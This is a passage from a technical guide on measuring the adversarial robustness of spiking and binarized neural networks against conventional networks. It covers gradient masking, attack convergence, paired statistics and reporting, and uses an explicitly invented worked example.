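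Luu tested the explanation by replacing max pooling with average pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Pooling | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEW-ResNet18 | Max | 73.8 | 47.0 | 34.3 |
| SEW-ResNet18 | Average | 75.8 | 45.7 | 25.7 |
| SEW-ResNet34 | Max | 74.2 | 49.2 | 37.0 |
| SEW-ResNet34 | Average | 76.2 | 48.7 | 29.8 |
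| SEW-ResNet50 | Max | 73.3 | 51.1 | 40.6 |
| SEW-ResNet50 | Average | 75.3 | 49.9 | 33.3 |

With average pooling, the networks had denser gradients and slightly higher clean accuracy, but their accuracy under PGD was 7 to 9 points lower. Luu interprets this as a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. But the pooling also affects the gradients that PGD follows, so the attack may have become stronger without the networks becoming easier to fool.

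An experiment to distinguish real robustness from gradient masking has to leave the trained network unchanged. It would keep max pooling in the forward pass but spread the gradient over the whole window in the backward pass. If PGD accuracy for SEW-ResNet50 stayed near 40.6% with this and other estimators, the case for real robustness would be much stronger. If it dropped to 20%, at least half of the measured robustness would have come from masking. A second test would run a gradient-free search only on the pixels with a slope of zero. If the network were really insensitive to those pixels, the search would have almost no effect.

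Luu ran neither test and used no gradient-free or transfer attacks. Luu acknowledges that masked gradients may have affected the results, and responds by measuring the gradient's norm in each layer. A norm above zero shows that the gradient hasn't vanished, but not that it points in a useful direction. The attack could also have lost information in the input encoder, which turns each pixel value into a series of weighted binary spikes.

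Other results give some support to each side. Xu and colleagues fooled an undefended SEW-ResNet18 on over 90% of the CIFAR-10 images it had classified correctly, so the architecture alone does not protect a network. However, their SNN differed in its training and in how it received input. Wang and colleagues tested adversarially trained SNNs with and without a penalty that makes gradients sparse. The penalty raised robust accuracy by 14.6 points under the ordinary attack and by 11.4 points under their strongest one. Most of the measured benefit remained under a much better attack, which suggests that training for sparse gradients can make a network more robust.

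### Networks without a usable gradient

Binarized networks, like spiking ones, leave an attacker without a gradient. They restrict activations to two values, so their activation function is also a step, and their developers usually train them with a straight-through estimate. An SNN that runs for a single time step is essentially a binarized network. If an attack using one gradient estimator does poorly, that is weak evidence of robustness for either kind of network.

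Weightless neural networks go further, because they have no trained weights to differentiate. Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, study WiSARD, the standard network of this kind. It classifies an input in three steps:

1. Compare each input value with a series of thresholds. With thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a value of 0.7 becomes 1110.
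2. Divide the resulting bits into groups, and look up each group in a separate memory for every class.
3. Choose the class whose memories recognize the most groups from training.

A perturbation that crosses no threshold has no effect, so the network can appear naturally robust. A direct gradient attack is impossible, so Coutinho and colleagues train a differentiable substitute model to imitate the network, craft adversarial images on it with gradient attacks, and feed them to the original. They also use simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse step to avoid getting stuck. They use random noise only to measure sensitivity, not as an attack.

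These attacks show that the apparent protection depends heavily on where the thresholds lie. On MNIST, using more thresholds for each pixel could greatly increase attack success while hardly changing clean accuracy. In neural networks that detect computer intrusions, perturbations made the classifier accept many malicious connections as normal, even where its overall accuracy stayed high.

WiSARD's simple structure also allows a proof of robustness for some inputs. For example, if an input has the values 0.34 and 0.74 and an attacker can change each by at most 0.07, the only thresholds above within reach are 0.4 for the first value and 0.8 for the second, so at most two bits can change. If the bits within reach belong to $q$ groups, the correct class can lose at most $q$ points and a rival can gain at most $q$, so a lead of more than $2q$ guarantees that the attack can't change the prediction.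 In this example, the two bits belong to at most two groups, so a lead of five is enough.

The same reasoning applies to the first layer of an SNN with direct encoding. For a neuron with 27 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.1, a perturbation of 8/255 changes the total input by at most 0.085 per time step. Without a leak, the neuron's potential can shift by at most 0.34 over four steps. If every neuron's potential stays further from the threshold than its maximum shift at every step, the perturbation cannot change any spike in the layer, whatever gradient the attacker uses. Large SNNs will rarely meet this condition. The first layer of one VGG-11 that Özdenizci and Legenstein examined has 262,144 neurons, and a perturbation of 8/255 visibly changed its spikes.

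## Combining the results into a verdict: a worked comparison

These attacks and checks produce many accuracies, which may support different conclusions. The invented example below shows how to reach a verdict from such results. It compares an ANN with a directly trained SNN that has the same layers. The tester adversarially trained three copies of each network on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds, using direct encoding for the SNN. All attacks use the same 1,000 test images and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

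### Step 1: take the worst result for each image

The table shows how many images the first copy of each network classifies correctly. In the last two rows, an image counts only if the network gets it right under every attack in the group.

| Invented example | ANN | SNN |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 800 | 750 |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy (training surrogate for the SNN) | 405 | 455 |
| Best white-box attack (score-ratio loss for the ANN, ASSG with SA-PGD for the SNN) | 396 | 402 |
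| Square Attack | 470 | 480 |
| Images transferred from several ANNs and SNNs | 520 | 545 |
| White-box attacks combined | 393 | 371 |
| All attacks combined | 390 | 360 |

When each network is scored under its most damaging single attack, the SNN classifies 402 images correctly and the ANN 396. When all attacks are combined, the ANN leads by 390 to 360. The order changes because the other attacks fooled the SNN on 42 more images, but the ANN on only six more.

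Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring each image by its worst attack, but note that the result is often very close to accuracy under the strongest single attack. The gap can be larger for SNNs. In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, the accuracy of five SNNs under FGSM was 3.9 to 5.8 points lower when 19 gradient estimators were combined than with the best single estimator for each network.

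Combining attacks works best when they fail for different reasons. AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD, Square Attack, and an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary. When Croce and Hein ran it on published defenses, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and the accuracy was more than 10% lower for 13 models.

The SNN usually faces more attempts than the ANN because testing it requires several estimators. The extra attempts don't create false errors for a deterministic network, since every success is a real adversarial example, but they can for a Poisson-encoded SNN. If such a network classifies an image correctly in 95% of random draws, the image has only a 36% chance of being classified correctly in all 20 independent attempts, even if none of the perturbations has any effect. The tester should therefore use one set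 of draws to choose the most damaging perturbation for each image and another set to score it.

### Step 2: estimate the uncertainty

The two networks see the same images, so the tester can compare them image by image. Suppose both first copies withstand all attacks on 290 images, only the ANN does on 100, only the SNN does on 70, and neither does on 540. The difference (SNN minus ANN) is −30 images, or −3.0 percentage points. With $b = 100$, $c = 70$ and $n = 1000$, its standard error is

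$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,} = 0.013,$$

or 1.3 points, which gives a 95% interval from −5.5 to −0.5. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 170 images on which the networks differ. If each network were equally likely to win such an image, a split at least as uneven as 100 to 70 would occur about 2% of the time. A tester who ignored the pairing would get a wider interval, from −7.2 to +1.2, and might conclude that there was no clear difference.

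This interval applies only to these two trained networks. The other copies give different results:

| Robust accuracy, all attacks | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANN | 39.0 | 37.0 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 1.0 |
| SNN | 36.0 | 38.0 | 34.0 | 36.0 | 2.0 |

The mean difference is −2.0 points. With three copies of each network, the 95% interval based on the spread between copies is

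$$-2.0 \pm 2.78\sqrt{\frac{1.0^2 + 2.0^2}{3}} = -2.0 \pm 3.6,$$

or −5.6 to +1.6. The factor 2.78 comes from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom and is larger than the usual 1.96 because six networks give only a rough estimate of the spread. The interval treats the 1,000 images as fixed, so the full uncertainty is somewhat larger.

More images would not solve the problem, because image-level intervals leave out the variation between training runs. With 10,000 images and the same percentages, the interval for the first pair would narrow to between −3.8 and −2.2. If the second pair disagreed on a similar share of images, its interval would run from +0.2 to +1.8. The tester would have two precise results with opposite signs. A claim about architectures requires more trained copies of each network. If the means and standard deviations stayed the same, seven copies of each would be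 just enough to exclude zero.

Each copy should repeat the whole training procedure, including training a new ANN if the SNN starts from converted weights. Random restarts of an attack are no substitute, because they leave the network unchanged. Published comparisons often don't report the spread over training seeds. The result tables from Özdenizci and Legenstein and from Wang and colleagues, for example, give only one number per entry.

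### Step 3: attack both networks until more effort stops helping

The figures of 39.0% and 36.0% for the first copies come from attacks that the tester continued until doubling the effort made almost no difference. Stopping earlier would have changed the order:

| Invented example | ANN | SNN | SNN minus ANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 iterations, one gradient estimator | 42.0 | 48.0 | +6.0 |
| 500 gradient evaluations per image | 39.8 | 41.0 | +1.2 |
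| Until doubling the effort changes almost nothing | 39.0 | 36.0 | −3.0 |

Attacks with the same number of iterations can require very different amounts of computation. An iteration that tries five estimators needs five gradients, and one that averages ten draws of a Poisson encoder needs ten. Counting gradient evaluations instead of iterations corrects for this. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) counts every forward and backward pass through the network as a query.

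Equal budgets are useful for measuring what an attacker can do with limited resources, such as how much damage is possible in a minute. They don't make a worst-case comparison fair, because attacks on different networks converge at different speeds. When Scionis and colleagues tripled the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 queries per image, measured robust accuracy under L-infinity attacks fell by at most 0.6 points on any of 30 defended ANNs. But Wang and colleagues' attacks on SNNs were still improving slightly after 1,000 iterations.

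Only attacks run to convergence support a worst-case claim, because true robust accuracy doesn't depend on the number of iterations. Carlini and colleagues argue that hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 iterations but not 1,000. They recommend testing for convergence by doubling the number of iterations and checking that the attack doesn't succeed more often. Gradient-free attacks may take much longer to converge, and Carlini and colleagues consider more than 100,000 queries normal for them. The 5,000 queries that Özdenizci and Legenstein allowed for Square Attack may therefore have been too few.

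If the tester keeps every successful perturbation, more attack effort can never raise measured accuracy. Scionis and colleagues use this to save time by attacking an established defense with the full budget and a new one with a third of it. If the new one does worse, they reject it without running the rest of the attack. In the invented comparison, the tester could stop attacking an SNN once its accuracy fell clearly below the ANN's final 39%. This shortcut is reliable only if the ANN's figure is close to its true value, since a better attack could lower that too. It also can't show that an SNN is more robust, because one that is still ahead after a third of the budget may fall behind later.

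Convergence shows only that the chosen attacks would find few more adversarial examples. Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based white-box attacks and warn that these do not faithfully evaluate models with non-differentiable components, so their set of attacks would not be enough to evaluate an SNN.

### Step 4: choose a measure that fits the claim

The networks also differ in clean accuracy. Suppose the averages over three copies are 80% for the ANN and 75% for the SNN. Retraining to close this gap would be best. If that fails, the choice of measure affects the ranking:

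| Invented example, averages | ANN | SNN | Looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 38.0 | 36.0 | ANN |
| Loss in accuracy | 42.0 | 39.0 | SNN |
| Attack success on correctly classified images | 52.5 | 52.0 | SNN, barely |

Loss in accuracy is the least suitable measure, because a network can't lose more accuracy than it starts with. If an attack reduces both networks to zero, the one with lower clean accuracy loses less and so looks more robust. In Özdenizci and Legenstein's CIFAR-100 pair with standard adversarial training, the SNN lost 3.1 points less than the ANN, but the ANN had higher robust accuracy, and the attack succeeded on a smaller share of the images it had classified correctly.

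The success rate on correctly classified images has a different weakness: each network has its own set of such images. The less accurate network's set may exclude the hardest images because it already misclassifies them without an attack. Comparing the networks only on images that both classify correctly avoids this problem. Suppose the first copies of the ANN and the SNN correctly classify the same 690 clean images. If the attacks fool the ANN on 320 of them and the SNN on 340, the success rates are 46.4% and 49.3%, so the ANN is more robust by this measure.

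For most claims, robust accuracy is the best measure to report, together with clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues point out that a drop in clean accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are rare. If an attacker perturbs a share $p$ of all inputs, the expected accuracy in percent is $80 - 42p$ for the ANN and $75 - 39p$ for the SNN. The ANN has the higher expected accuracy for every $p$ from 0 to 1, although the SNN scores better on two of the three measures in the table.

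The ranking may also depend on the perturbation limit. Here the ANN's lead shrinks from five points without an attack to two at 8/255. If it kept shrinking at that rate, the robust accuracy curves would cross at about 13/255. Scionis and colleagues ranked ten ImageNet models with AutoAttack at a range of L-infinity limits, and every model's rank changed by at least two places. They propose comparing the areas under the curves instead. The area equals the average size of the smallest successful perturbation, with images that are already misclassified counted as zero. For example, if the smallest successful perturbations for three images are 2/255, 6/255 and 10/255, the area is 6/255. A single average doesn't show whether the curves cross, so the tester should also show the curves.

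### Step 5: interpret the pattern

Combining all attacks gives the best estimate of worst-case robustness, but the tester should also look at the white-box and transfer results separately. These results can form four patterns.

| The SNN is ahead under | Other possible explanations | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Both protocols | Poor SNN gradients and sources that resemble the ANN; a better training recipe | Try new estimators and SNN sources; give the ANN the same extra training |
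| Neither | Weak adversarial training of the SNN; lower clean accuracy | Strengthen the SNN's training attack and compare at equal clean accuracy |
| Transfer only | Sources that resemble the ANN; weak attacks on the SNN sources | Report each source separately and improve the attack on the SNN sources |
| White-box only | Gradient masking in the SNN; sources that resemble the SNN | Keep the trained SNN and change only the backward pass; add gradient-free attacks |

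An SNN's lead under both white-box and transfer attacks, as with Sharmin and colleagues' VGG5 and ResNet20, is less convincing than it looks, because both tests can favor the SNN. Poor gradients can weaken white-box attacks on the SNN, and transfer attacks can favor it when they are generated on an ANN.

If the SNN is behind under both protocols, the evidence against it is fairly strong, since the most common errors would have made it look more robust. This is still only weak evidence about spiking in general, because better training might have produced a more robust SNN.

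If the SNN leads only under transfer attacks, as with their VGG11, the result supports a claim only about the transferred images. A lead only under white-box attacks is the most suspicious pattern, because weak attacks on the SNN, which are common, would produce it. The tester should therefore assume gradient masking until several different attacks fail to reveal it.

In the invented comparison, the first SNN is 2.2 points less accurate than the ANN under the combined white-box attacks but 2.5 points more accurate under transfer attacks. The next experiment should therefore separate the transfer results by source. Suppose that on images from ANN sources, the ANN's accuracy is 53% and the SNN's is 64%, while on images from SNN sources, the ANN's is 64% and the SNN's is 56.5%. Each network then resists attacks from the other family better than attacks from its own.

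At 8/255 and with these training recipes, there is no evidence that the SNN is more robust than the ANN in the worst case. The SNN is an estimated two points less robust, but training variation alone means the difference could be anywhere from a deficit of 5.6 points to a lead of 1.6. The SNN does better against images crafted on ANNs, at least in the first pair of networks, which matters if attackers have only ANNs.

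### What to disclose

Readers can check such a verdict only if the tester reports the following:

- the claim, the attacker it assumes, the perturbation limit and the point at which the perturbation enters each network
- both training recipes, and the clean and robust accuracy of every trained copy
- the SNN's neuron model, input encoding and number of time steps
- each gradient estimator in full, including the surrogate's shape and sharpness, the treatment of time and the reset, and the number of random draws
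- each attack's loss, step size, iterations and restarts, with the results of doubling the effort
- every transfer source, how it was trained, and how often the attack fooled the source itself
- the images used, and whether success rates cover all of them or only those first classified correctly

Carlini and colleagues recommend that testers adapt a few different attacks to the network instead of reporting a long table of nearly identical ones. They also ask for the code and the exact trained models behind the results, because checking a result can be very slow without them. They report that re-implementing the defenses for *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* took five times as long as evaluating them.

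The tester should also publish the result for every image, attack and trained copy. Anyone who later develops a better gradient estimator can then run it on the released networks, add its successes to the existing ones and recalculate the comparison.
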